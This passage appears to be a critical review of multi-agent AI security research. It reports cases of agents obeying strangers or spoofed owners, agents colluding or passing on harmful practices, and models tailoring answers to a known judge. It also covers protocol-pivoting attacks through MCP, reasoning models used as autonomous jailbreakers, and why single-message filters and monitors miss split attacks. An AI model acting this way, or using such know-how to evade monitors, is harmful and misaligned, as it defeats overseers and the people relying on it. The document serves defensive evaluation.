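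The differences between models are large, and more worrying than the average. Meta's Llama 4 complied with none of the six versions from a user or a document, but with four from a peer. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with three from a user, none from a document and five from a peer, and Claude Opus 4 with two, one and five. The DeepSeek model complied more often with a user than with a peer, at six versions and four. In general, the models that most often refused users and documents lost the most resistance when the instructions came from a peer, so a developer who chose a model for its resistance to ordinary prompt injection might get little of that resistance between agents.

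The researchers conclude that models apply different security policies to other agents than to people. That may be true, but the design can't establish it, because the message changed along with the route. On the first two routes, the command came with a message that pressed the model to run it. On the third, the second agent received only the command. A model might have refused on the first two routes because the message looked like an attack, and it might have run a bare command from a user as readily as one from another agent.

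The second agent's system prompt also told it that other agents would call on it to complete operations, so its developer had in effect given the peer the position of a user. A model that follows its developer's ranking should then generally follow that peer's instructions, although it should still have refused to install malware. The malware request therefore mainly tests refusal. A better test of whose instructions the agent obeys would use a request that is fine from one source and wrong from another, such as sending a customer file to a particular address.

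In a smaller follow-up on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the researchers replaced the command line with a tool meant only to check network connections. Malicious commands from users and documents still got through the tool on all three models. The peer attack failed on all three because the second agent passed only the harmless part of the request to the tool, but it worked again on all three when the researchers used a tool with broader options. A peer message is therefore not always the most dangerous route, and the receiving agent's tools may matter as much as the sender.

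These models are also old. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its release notes, but left developers' access unchanged at the time. The rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for current models, but they are a reason for developers to repeat the test, with matched wording, on whatever model they are about to use.

### Owners and strangers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes an experiment with more recent models. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with six agents and tried to make them misbehave. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent used OpenClaw and had its own virtual machine, where it could run any command. It also had an email account and access to Discord, a chat service where people and other agents could write to it.

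Each agent had an owner, the person who set it up and kept administrative control. Everyone else was a non-owner, including other people in the same chat. This ranking is simpler than OpenAI's, and it fits a personal assistant well because strangers may talk to the assistant but shouldn't be able to direct it.

Shapira and colleagues report eleven cases of failure, several of which concern obedience. Some agents complied with people who had no authority over them, and some were vulnerable to identity spoofing, in which someone pretends to be the owner. Chat programs show a name beside each message, and Shapira and colleagues warn against confusing this displayed identity with verified authority. A substitution test could therefore add a further comparison, in which the tester sends the same request from the owner's account, from a stranger's account, and from a stranger's account that displays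 the owner's name. An agent that obeys the first and third but refuses the second can rank the owner above a stranger, but can't detect a stranger using the owner's name.

Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another, which is harder to express as a ranking because an agent can pick up a bad habit without receiving an order. If one agent shares a method for completing a task and another adopts it, the second agent has arguably treated the message as information, in line with both companies' documents, but the result may still be unsafe. A substitution test that counts only compliance with requests would miss this. The tester would also have to check what the agent does on later tasks, after the conversation has ended.

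The experiment doesn't give rates for any of this. Shapira and colleagues looked for unknown weaknesses, for which one concrete counterexample is often enough, and they gave the agents few restrictions. They also describe failed attempts, in which agents refused to help with email spoofing, rejected a manipulation attempt and, once, coordinated with each other over a suspicious request. So the channel that spreads a bad practice can also carry a warning, as it did on Microsoft's platform.

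The two models can't really be compared either, because all the Kimi agents shared one chat server and both Claude agents shared another. Any difference between them could come from the model or from who they interacted with there.

People also started most of the agents' actions. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions even when they had permission to act alone. Shapira and colleagues judge that the agents could carry out well-defined tasks but couldn't reliably recognise when to defer to their owner. This is a problem for ranking sources of instructions, because an agent that asks whoever is in the chat for guidance may get it from a stranger.

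### Is protocol pivoting something new?

In October 2026, the press reported that Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security specialist, had carried out a further set of attacks on deployed systems, which he calls protocol pivoting. As Antipov (2026) explains in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, an attacker enters through one protocol, exploits the trust between components, and reaches abilities available only through another protocol. For example, one agent reads a malicious instruction and sends it as an ordinary task to a second agent. The second agent is connected to a Model Context Protocol server, which may hold passwords and have access to internal services. Each component appears to be doing its normal job.

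Mohiuddin demonstrated such attacks on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, the French government's digital service and the US federal government, according to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. In some scenarios, the attacker got a server to send requests to parts of a private network unreachable from outside.

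Two of the flaws have published severity scores on a scale from 0 to 10. One was in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects AI applications to databases. The toolbox could follow a redirect to an internal address without properly checking the destination. Google rated this flaw 8 and fixed it in version 1.5.0 by adding lists of permitted address ranges and blocking unsafe addresses. The other flaw, in a Rapid7 tool for exporting data, let an attacker insert data into a database query. It scored 2.7 and was fixed in September.

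Markus Vervier, of the security firm X41 D-Sec, objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a variety of prompt injection. He has a good case, because the attack begins with a prompt injection and can't proceed without one. Lee and Tiwari had also shown in 2024 that one agent could pass an injected instruction to another.

Mohiuddin's term draws attention to what happens after that first step. The second agent may accept a request from an agent it works with that it would have refused from an unknown sender, and the server behind it may accept whatever the second agent sends. Both are then confused deputies, even if neither receives text that looks like an attack. A developer who thinks only of prompt injection might filter outside text where it enters and leave the later connections unprotected.

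The two fixes suggest a third description, which is that these are ordinary software flaws. Checking addresses and cleaning up database queries are long-established repairs for such flaws, and they work whether the bad input comes from an agent or a person. The scores of 8 and 2.7 measure the individual flaws, not the danger of protocol pivoting as a class. A chain through servers without such flaws could still do harm if the second agent could delete files or send money.

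Vervier seems right about how the attack begins, and "confused deputy" already covers most of the rest. The new name may still be useful as a reminder to examine the points where one protocol hands over to another. The case for a separate class would be stronger if an attack succeeded even when every agent resisted prompt injection and every server checked its input, but the published accounts don't describe such an attack.

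A substitution test can show whether the second agent treats a request differently because another agent sent it, which would settle part of this dispute but not what to call the attack. If the second agent complies just as often when the request comes straight from an outsider, trust between agents adds nothing to the attack, and Vervier's description is sufficient. If it complies much more often when the request comes from another agent, the connection between the agents is a weakness that a filter on outside text won't remove.

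The test also can't measure how often an attack reaches the second agent. If the first agent forwards 30% of malicious requests and the second carries out 80% of those it receives, 24% succeed overall. A developer could reduce that figure by improving either agent, but a test of the second agent alone would measure only the 80%.

The test also can't show the developer how much authority a peer ought to have. Suppose the payment agent obeys the office assistant in 95% of runs. This could be what the company wanted if the assistant only passes on the finance manager's orders, or a serious weakness if it also reads the public inbox. The tester has to check the channel graph and ask the company to find out which it is.

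## Checking what filters on single messages miss

A developer who isn't sure that an agent will refuse harmful requests can put a filter in front of it. The filter works regardless of which senders the agent tends to obey, but it usually judges one message at a time, so it can miss exchanges that are harmful even though no single message is.

### How a filter scores a message

A filter of this kind is a classifier that scores how likely a text is to break some policy, such as a ban on hidden instructions, and blocks the text if the score is above a threshold. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks*, write the rule as S(x) > τ, where S(x) is the score of text x and τ is the threshold.

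The scores of harmful and harmless texts overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.9 a filter blocks 70% of harmful messages (the detection rate) and 1% of harmless ones (the false-alarm rate). Lowering the threshold to 0.6 might raise these rates to 85% and 6%. Developers commonly run the filter on harmless text, decide how many false alarms they can accept, and set the threshold accordingly.

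Filters also differ in the text they judge. Meta presented Llama Guard as a safeguard for "Human-AI Conversations", and Google's ShieldGemma moderates content. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups both with Qwen3Guard as models that classify inputs and outputs. Other filters are meant for agents. LlamaFirewall checks for prompt injection, unsafe code and agents that stray from their task. ToolSafe judges an agent's tool calls, and AgentDoG reviews the record of an agent's whole run.

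A filter that works well on one kind of text may do little on another. Kachuee, Htut and colleagues at Oracle found this in *MAS-Guard* (2026) when they tested filters on agents running on GPT-5.6-Terra. In a set of attacks on single agents, LlamaFirewall cut the attack success rate from 44.6% to 19.6%. In ACIArena, a set of 1,000 attacks on groups of agents, the rate went from 24.0% to 22.7%, which is within the margin of error.

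Oracle's own system did better once it checked the messages between agents. Checks inside each agent, on user requests, tool calls and tool results, left the ACIArena rate almost unchanged at 23.8%. The rate fell to 12.0% after the team added checks that compared the content of messages with a written description of each agent's role. In one example from another benchmark, a task about one student's quiz grew into a request for every student's individual records. The checks inside the agent allowed the request, but the comparison with the agent's role blocked it.

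Filters miss some harmful messages between agents because nobody ran the filters on them, or because the filters had no description of the receiving agent's job. Developers can fix both problems, but the role descriptions have to be good. In these tests, another AI model wrote them with access to the benchmark's documentation and sample cases. The remaining harmful messages are harder to catch because the evidence of harm isn't in the message.

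### Acceptable messages with an unacceptable total

Suppose five of the agents organising a village fair each invite 40 people to lunch in a tent that holds 150. Every invitation is polite, truthful and within the sender's instructions, and all 200 people turn up. None of the invitations would warrant blocking if a filter scored them one by one.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove a limit on what any filter can do in such cases. Let D be the share of messages from harmful exchanges that the filter flags, and F the share of ordinary messages that it flags. Then

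D − F ≤ TV,

where TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of message. This distance is the largest gap, over all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a message from a harmful exchange falls in the set and the probability that an ordinary message does. It is 0 if the two kinds are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

The limit holds because a filter in effect picks out a set of texts to flag. D is the probability that a message from a harmful exchange falls in that set, and F is the probability that an ordinary message does. D − F therefore can't exceed the largest such gap for any set, which is the distance. The same limit applies to filters that flag some texts at random. If the distance is 0.02, a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate will catch at most 3% of messages from harmful exchanges, however capable the model behind it.

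This result applies only when each part of an attack looks this ordinary. It doesn't show how often that happens in real attacks, and a filter can still catch a part that contains a suspicious word or address. In Hu and Wang's experiments on harm split among agents, detection returned only when a monitor judged the parts together and in a form that revealed their combined effect.

That last condition also matters in the tent example. Even if someone pasted all five invitations into one text, a filter for fraud or abuse would still find nothing. The monitor has to add up the guests and compare the total with the tent's capacity of 150.

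### A request that changes on the way

The names of the fair's cake judges are secret until the day of the fair. The judging agent won't give them to a contestant, so a contestant's assistant asks the catering agent to check the judges' lunches and report who is coming. The catering agent then writes its own message to the judging agent, asking for the judges' names so that it can print place cards. This message doesn't mention the contestant or the assistant's request to find out who is coming.

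The catering agent might write exactly the same sentence when it really does need place cards. A filter that reads only that sentence must score it the same both times, so any fixed threshold blocks both requests or neither. This is the extreme case of Hu and Wang's limit, where the distance is zero. Microsoft's relay, in which a friendly questionnaire drew out medical details, seems to have come close to this case.

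A filter has a better chance one hop earlier, on the contestant's message to the catering agent, because that is the last text in which the contestant appears. But the judging agent's developer may be unable to see that message. If the catering agent belongs to another company, a guard can still check its input and output, provided that the developer controls the system that carries the messages. Even then, the guard needs a record of provenance to connect the two.

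### Facts that become sensitive together

The registration agent is allowed to tell anyone which baker has which entry number, because the stewards need this to set out the tables. The scoring agent is allowed to publish the score for each entry number. Anyone who asks both agents can work out whose cake came last, which the committee had promised to keep secret. Neither answer breaks a rule, and each looks like a harmless list when a filter checks it alone.

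The same thing can happen with more serious information. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) describes a company in which one agent can match customer numbers to names, another knows what each customer bought, and a third holds insurance claims. Someone who combines their answers can learn that a man with no diagnosed heart condition is buying heart-monitoring equipment.

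Patil and colleagues built 119 artificial scenarios of this kind. In each, a questioning agent queried other agents that each held part of the data, trying to piece together a sensitive fact in one run and a harmless fact in another. The questioner was given a correct plan, so the results approximate the most that could leak. In the table, the first figure is the share of sensitive cases in which the questioner failed, and the second is the share of harmless cases in which it succeeded, so higher is better for both.

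| How the agents decided whether to answer | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from their own data only | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Estimating what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Several votes by the same agent | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| Votes by all agents, with a shared history | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

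Patil and colleagues call the first figure a blocking rate, but it also includes cases where the questioner made a mistake. With Qwen3-32B, in the top row, the questioner failed in 31.1% of sensitive cases and 31.1% of harmless ones. Gemini's two failure rates also match, at 34.1%. We would expect matching rates if the agents didn't distinguish sensitive cases from harmless ones. GPT-5 did distinguish between them to some extent.

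The bottom row is the most relevant here because the agents pooled their records of what the questioner had asked and what each had answered, then voted, with a single vote to refuse being enough. Pooling wasn't necessary for a high blocking rate, since one agent that voted several times without the others' records did even better on two of the three models. The shared history seems to improve the second figure. Agents that can check what the questioner already has refuse fewer harmless questions, because they don't need to refuse as often to be safe.

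The agents, not a separate filter, made these decisions, and the data were synthetic. But a filter that read only one answer would lack the same information.

### Why a stricter threshold doesn't help

The obvious response to missed attacks is to lower the threshold so that the filter blocks more. In a long exchange this soon becomes expensive. Suppose the agents send 200 harmless messages to plan the fair, and the filter has a 1% false-alarm rate per message. If its errors are independent, the probability that it blocks none of them is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore

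1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%.

The errors probably aren't independent. Messages within a task resemble each other, so a filter that wrongly blocks one message about knives for the cake stall may block the next one too. False alarms would then cluster in fewer tasks, and the 87% would be too high. The average would still be two false alarms per task, or ten if the filter wrongly blocked 5% of messages.

To keep the chance of any false alarm in the task to 5%, again assuming independent errors, the developer would need a false alarm rate of about 0.026% per message, or one in 3,900. That means raising the threshold, which lets more harmful messages through.

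Hu and Wang's limit shows that a developer gains little by accepting more false alarms when the messages look ordinary. With a distance of 0.02, going from 1% to 10% false alarms raises the highest possible detection rate from 3% to 12%. The fair's organisers would have to review 20 harmless messages per task, and the filter would still miss at least 88% of the messages from harmful exchanges. For the place cards, where the distance is zero, the filter would flag the dishonest request only as often as the honest one.

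### Following the whole sequence

A monitor can instead collect evidence over several messages and raise one alarm for the sequence. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed DART, a method that does this with the model's internal state, the long list of numbers a model computes as it processes text. DART reads this state each time the agent receives new text, such as a user's request or a tool's reply.

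From earlier examples of safe and unsafe runs, the researchers work out a direction, u, in which the state tends to move when an agent is heading towards unsafe behaviour. If h₀ is the state after the system prompt and hᵢ₊₁ the state after piece i, that piece contributes

rᵢ = (hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ) · u.

DART adds up these contributions and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Several small steps can therefore trigger an alarm that none of them would trigger alone. An investigator can then start with the piece that contributed most.

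Harmless text also moves the state a little, and adding up the movements includes these. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust u to ignore the average movement in harmless runs and the main ways those runs vary. On ASEval, where one or two harmful instructions appear in an otherwise normal run, this raised the detection rate from 7–40%, depending on the model, to 60–85%.

The evaluation of DART covered six open-weight models, with 40 harmful and 40 harmless runs per model on each of two benchmarks. DART raised no false alarms on ASEval, although zero in 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7% for any one model. On MT-AgentRisk, where the user splits a harmful task into requests that look acceptable one by one, DART detected every attack but raised false alarms in 12% of harmless runs on average. AgentSpec, which checks each tool call against hand-written rules, detected none of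 these attacks.

Detecting an attack didn't always stop it. After an alarm, DART adds a reminder that quotes the suspicious text and tells the agent not to act on it. On MT-AgentRisk, this cut the attack success rate from 84% to 25%, compared with 55% for ToolShield, an earlier defence that gives the agent fixed safety advice about its tools. On ASEval, the rate fell from 97% to 52%. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent's final reply wasn't a refusal, which is not quite the same as causing harm.

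In a separate test with 15 attacks, the reminder raised the attacks' success rate against one small model from 33% to 87%. The researchers think the model read the quoted instruction as a new one and followed it. If agents are set up to warn each other about attacks, a warning that quotes the attack may also pass it on.

All of these tests used user requests and tool replies within one agent's run, not peer messages. The method may be hard to extend to several agents. Wang and colleagues learn a separate direction for each model, with no obvious way to add up small movements in five different agents. The method also needs access to the model's internal state, which a company won't have for a partner's agent. And in a check on one model, the signal responded to 98% of harmless instructions presented in the same format as an attack. Agents that delegate work regularly send each other instructions,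 so the false-alarm rate could be much higher among them.

In August 2026, Li and colleagues published a different defence that records the dialogue between a user and a model. It scores each new message by also counting earlier ones, with less weight on older messages. A coordinating component then decides whether to answer normally, delay, refuse or give a harmless but misleading answer that wastes the attacker's time. Li and colleagues describe the components as cooperating agents, but they are all parts of the defence.

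Their dataset, EMRA, has 5,200 adversarial queries in 100 dialogues. They compared their defence with five others on three models. On each model, it had the lowest average success rate for multi-turn attacks, at 1.1% for GPT-5, 2.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.0% for DeepSeek-V3. The best of the other defences had rates of 3.0%, 2.8% and 6.8%, so the advantage was small on Gemini and DeepSeek. On a separate set, half adversarial and half harmless, the defence detected 98% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 9% of the harmless queries. If only one query in 100 were an attack, as might happen in ordinary use, about nine in ten alarms would be false.

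This defence doesn't address the overfull tent, because every turn in EMRA is a complete attack attempt that a filter could judge without seeing the others. Li and colleagues say that attacks which spread a goal over harmless-looking turns are a different problem. They also didn't test messages between agents, where misleading answers would be risky. A wrongly suspected agent could receive a false answer and pass it on to others as fact.

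*QuadSentinel* (2025) describes a design closer to what a group of agents needs. Its guard intercepts every interaction, tracks which conditions are true, and maintains a threat score for each agent, which would let it detect an agent that behaves a little suspiciously many times. But these scores can also flag the wrong agent. In the fair's case, the catering agent would look suspicious for asking about the judges, while the contestant's assistant had sent only one message about lunch.

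Detection rates for sequences should also be checked to make sure the monitor isn't exploiting a flaw in the benchmark. On R-Judge, a collection of safe and unsafe agent runs, Hu and Wang found that a classifier that used only the lengths of the runs did almost as well as one that used their text. Given a random pair of one safe and one unsafe run, the length-only classifier would pick out the unsafe one about 94% of the time. When they matched the lengths, it did no better than chance. Wang and colleagues checked for an effect of length in one model and found that a long harmless text without instructions did not set off their signal.

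### The case for keeping single-message filters

Filters on single messages are still useful because many attacks are not subtle. A filter can stop a message that openly asks for malware or someone's password before the receiving agent reads it. In the Oracle tests on single agents, ToolSafe, which judges one tool call at a time, cut the attack success rate from 44.6% to 4.3%, but it also lowered the agents' performance on harmless tasks below Oracle's threshold for acceptable performance. LlamaFirewall let more attacks through but kept performance at an acceptable level.

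Single-message filters are also relatively easy to run. A filter needs only the message it is checking, so it can work without a log of the whole exchange or the cooperation of other companies. The checks still take computing power, and Oracle's run on a separate model with 26 billion parameters. But they run in parallel, and simple rules skip the messages that don't need them. A monitor that follows the sequence has to store and connect messages, and it may not have enough evidence to act until the last invitation has gone out.

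A developer can use a message filter and a sequence monitor together. If each missed 40% of attacks and their misses were independent, only 16% would get past both. The real figure would probably be higher, because an attack made of ordinary-looking messages is hard for both to detect. Adding the monitor still lets the developer set the filter's threshold high enough that only blatant text triggers it, which keeps false alarms rare even in a task of 200 messages.

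## Testing with one model assigned to attack another

A fixed list of attacks shows how an agent and its filters handle only those attacks. A real attacker reads the replies and tries something else. To imitate this, testers often assign one language model to attack another.

### The standard test

Suppose the organisers of the village fair want to test whether a persistent contestant could get the cake judges' names out of the judging agent.

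1. They write down a goal, which is to make the judging agent reveal the names.
2. They put the goal in the attacker model's system prompt, where the target can't see it. The target keeps the system prompt it has in normal use.
3. The attacker sends a message, reads the target's reply and writes the next message. This continues up to a limit, such as ten messages.
4. A judge, usually a third model, scores each reply, for instance from 0 for a refusal to 5 for a full list of names.
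5. The organisers repeat the test with other goals and other models, then calculate the attack success rate.

The test is easy to repeat because no person has to take part in the conversation. The attacker model attacks only on the organisers' instructions, so the organisers are the originator and the model is a carrier.

### Choices that change the score

The choice of attacker can matter as much as the choice of target. In *Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* (2025), an attacker model writes difficult scenarios, which other agents then work through alone or together. When Amazon's Nova Lite wrote the scenarios, judges found that agents running on Nova Pro behaved unsafely in 14.5% of cases, compared with 65.3% when DeepSeek R1 wrote them by the same method. DeepSeek R1 wasn't always the more effective attacker, though. With another method of writing scenarios, agents running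 on Claude 3.7 behaved unsafely in 66.6% of cases when Nova Lite was the attacker and 17.2% when DeepSeek R1 was.

The tester also has to choose whether to measure unsafe behavior per agent or per scenario. In one set of these simulations, agents behaved unsafely in 56.1% of cases, but 70% of the scenarios contained at least one unsafe agent. If every scenario had two agents and exactly one of them misbehaved, the two rates would be 50% and 100%.

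An attack's success is easiest to define when no judge has to interpret the result. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) had agents bargain over coffee beans that were worth $4 each to the seller and $8 each to the buyer, so a seller that accepted less than $4 made a loss. The attacker was a GPT-5 buyer given one of about 30,000 unusual negotiating strategies that a model had generated from Wikipedia articles. Sellers made a loss in 0.2% of negotiations when they ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.5% on GPT-5 and 17.1% on the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

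As a control, GPT-5 bargained with itself 1,000 times without these strategies and never made a loss. Zero losses in 1,000 rounds is consistent with a true loss rate of up to about 0.3%, so the strategies probably caused most of GPT-5's losses. The control is weaker evidence about Gemini, whose 0.2% loss rate is within that range.

The risk from an attack depends on both its success rate and the number of attempts. Even a rate of 0.5% may be too high if the attacker can keep trying. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss over 200 independent negotiations with GPT-5 would be about 63%.

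Where a judge is necessary, the rule for combining scores from several judges also matters. The kaleidoscopic tests use the worst score from any judge. If three judges each wrongly marked 5% of safe replies as unsafe, and their errors were independent, this rule would wrongly mark about 14% of safe replies. Averaging the scores would produce fewer false alarms but could hide a serious failure that only one judge detected.

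### Four attackers against nine targets

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) report an overall success rate of 97.14% in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, published in *Nature Communications*. They set four reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, against nine target models. Each of the 36 pairs had one ten-turn conversation about each of 70 harmful requests, in areas such as cybercrime and weapons, for a total of 2,520 conversations and 25,200 target replies. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5. Only a 5 counted as success, and it required detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

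The 97.14% figure means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 attacker-target pairs reached a score of 5. The probability that a given attacker succeeds against a given target could be far lower.

An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. If each of 36 pairs succeeded on a request 10% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that at least one succeeded would be

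1 − 0.9^36 ≈ 98%.

This example illustrates pooling but doesn't estimate the rates in the study, where the pairs differed greatly and their successes were surely not independent. If the same 10% of requests worked for every pair and the rest worked for none, the pooled rate would be only 10%. A reader can't tell from the pooled figure alone which of these possibilities is true.

The results for individual targets are more informative. A request counts in this table if any of the four attackers succeeded with it.

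| Target | Requests with a successful attack |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.9% |
| o4-mini | 34.3% |
| GPT-4o | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.0% |

These figures still combine the results of four attackers. For Claude 4 Sonnet, 2.9% is two requests, so at most eight of its 280 conversations succeeded. For DeepSeek-V3, at least 63 of 280 (22.5%) succeeded, and the true number could be much higher.

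The attackers' success rates varied just as widely. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87.1%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71.4% and Qwen3 235B on 12.9%. Qwen3 often told the target its plan, and it sometimes confused the roles and tried to prevent the jailbreak it was supposed to carry out.

Only 2.3% to 7.9% of replies received a 5, depending on the category of request. This per-reply rate understates the danger, because an attacker needs only one such reply out of ten, and some attackers stopped pressing once they had it. The share of the 2,520 conversations that succeeded would be easier to interpret than either extreme.

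### What the controls can establish

In the first control, Hagendorff and colleagues gave the 70 requests directly to the targets. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate of top scores, at 4.3%, compared with 90% in the main experiment. The conversations clearly made a difference, but some of it may come from the number of attempts, since the attackers had four ten-turn conversations to succeed with each request. Sending the direct request 40 times would have been a closer comparison.

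In the second control, the attacker was DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. Across ten randomly chosen requests, only four of 900 replies reached the top score. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for a high success rate. That conclusion seems too strong, because they tested only one non-reasoning model in this comparison, and it may be a poor attacker for other reasons. Qwen3 235B's results also show that a reasoning model can fail at the task.

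The word "autonomous" in the title also needs qualification. Nobody intervened during the conversations, but the attackers had a detailed system prompt that the researchers had refined through extensive testing. When given only a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attackers appeared unable to succeed. Their methods also mostly matched those the prompt suggested. The study shows that one well-prepared instruction can replace a great deal of human work, which is worrying, but it does not show that these models would attack each other without being instructed to.

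Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which more capable models become better at undermining other models' safeguards. The mechanism is plausible, but measuring a trend would require testing successive generations of models against the same targets, and all the models in this study date from 2025 or earlier.

The scoring seems fairly reliable. The researchers rated 100 replies themselves, and their average scores were close to those of the judge models. But the judge models agreed with each other only moderately on the exact category, which matters because a 5 counts as success and a 4 does not. Gemini 2.5 Flash served as an attacker, a target and a judge.

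The same set-up can test a defence. The researchers added a fixed reminder to every message the targets received, telling them to refuse if the conversation had turned towards harm. With the reminder in place, only five of 900 attacking messages from DeepSeek-R1 led to a top score. The researchers didn't measure whether the reminder also made the targets refuse harmless requests.

### Attacks on a team of agents

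*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, November 2025) extends this kind of test from a pair of models to a team. The benchmark contains 300 fixed attack cases and 100 harmless tasks. The cases cover education, law, finance, healthcare and news, with a team of four agents in each field. In the legal team, for example, one agent does research and another drafts documents.

The benchmark has 50 cases for each of six attacks. One is indirect prompt injection, as in the recruiter's CV. In direct prompt injection, the malicious instruction is in the user's request. In impersonation, the request falsely claims to come from someone in authority. The other three give harmful system prompts to agents inside the team. A Byzantine agent produces wrong or nonsensical output, contradicting agents give conflicting information, and colluding agents work together towards the attacker's goal.

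Kavathekar and colleagues ran these cases on ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, using two frameworks for teams of agents, AutoGen and CrewAI. The table averages their model-by-model attack success rates for three ways of organising a team in AutoGen: a central agent assigns the work, the agents take fixed turns, or each agent chooses who goes next.

| Attack | Central agent | Fixed turns | Agents choose |
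|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| Impersonation | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| Byzantine agent | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Contradicting agents | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Colluding agents | 4% | 13% | 3% |

The two attacks that arrive in the user's request are the most successful, and they could also target a single model. Collusion, which needs several agents, scores lowest, partly because some cases counted as successes only if both agents completed their part, and in several cases only one did. In nearly all the other collusion cases, the agents tried to carry out the task and failed. Very few refused, so the low score is not evidence that the agents resisted.

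Each model's result also has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, because it is based on only fifty cases. The paper's text gives a range of 2% to 16% for collusion, but the detailed scores run from 0% to 34%.

Kavathekar and colleagues found higher safety scores with CrewAI than with AutoGen. Much of this difference comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which refused far more often in CrewAI. Its safety score was 13.9 out of 100 with fixed turns in AutoGen and 91.5 in CrewAI's sequential arrangement. When a central agent assigned the work, the six other models tested in both frameworks averaged 30.5 in CrewAI and 30.9 in AutoGen. In the sequential arrangement, they averaged about five points higher in CrewAI.

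The harmless tasks also help identify teams that score well on safety only because they rarely complete any task. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had the best safety score of any model in AutoGen with fixed turns, at 54.5, but its team completed only 17% of the harmless tasks.

### Telling a model whom it faces

Attackers usually research their victims, so a tester has to decide whether to tell the attacker model which model it is attacking. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies "interlocutor awareness", a model's ability to recognise its conversation partner and adapt to it.

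The researchers first showed models single answers from other models and asked which family each came from. The models recognised their own family best, many with over 90% accuracy. Among other families, GPT models were somewhat easier to identify. Average accuracy was 33.8% for targets released before the identifying model's training data ended, and 14.9% for later ones. An attacker therefore can't rely on recognising a new model from its style, but someone could tell the attacker which model it is facing.

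In the second part, Choi and colleagues told models which model would use or judge their output. When a model explaining mathematics problems knew which model would solve them, weaker solvers' accuracy rose by up to 10%. When models knew which model was judging, they also tended to write answers that the judge preferred. The exceptions included DeepSeek, which did worse when it knew that it would be judging itself. A tester therefore has good reason to hide the judge's identity from the models under test.

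For jailbreaks, however, naming the target brought no significant gain. The abstract mentions "increased jailbreak susceptibility", which sounds stronger than this result. That claim seems to rest on a correlation of 0.39 across models between adapting well to a known judge and benefiting from knowing the target. The main part of the study used nine models, and with that few, a correlation of this size could easily be chance. It would need about 26 independent data points to reach the usual significance threshold.

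The targets may also have been too well protected for a small advantage to show, as Choi and colleagues suggest. The attackers only reworded requests from a standard set, so the experiment provides little evidence about an attacker with a long conversation and access to published weaknesses of the target.

### A marketplace and a network

Microsoft has tested agents in two settings, with apparently opposite results. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which assistant agents shop for customers and service agents sell for competing businesses. The agents can search, exchange messages, propose orders and pay. All the data are invented, including the Mexican restaurants, their menus and their prices.

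According to Huang and colleagues, smaller models in this market, such as Qwen3-4B, were very vulnerable to prompt injection, as was GPT-4o, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. They contrast this with Microsoft's later tests on a live network of agents, where even GPT-5 struggled, and suggest that scale makes the problem worse.

That may be right, but the two tests can't establish it, because they differed in both model and setting. A Claude model got the good result in the market, while the network ran on OpenAI models. GPT-5 may be easier to manipulate than Claude in any setting, or the network may be harder for every model.

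The attacks also differed. An assistant in the market has some reason to be suspicious because it deals with businesses that want its customer's money, whereas the worm's request in the network came from what looked like a colleague. Microsoft Research also gives no success rates for the network that are comparable to those from the market.

Huang and colleagues also describe malicious messages as spreading through more than 100 agents, but the worm in the original account reached only six.

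A fair comparison would need at least four results, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each facing the same attack in both settings. If both models did worse in the network, the setting would be the likely cause. If only GPT-5 did badly, and it did so in both settings, the likely cause would be the model itself.

### What fixed roles leave out

An attacker-and-target test normally ends once the judge scores the target's reply. In a network, the harm may start only after that, because the target can pass the attack to other models in its next message.

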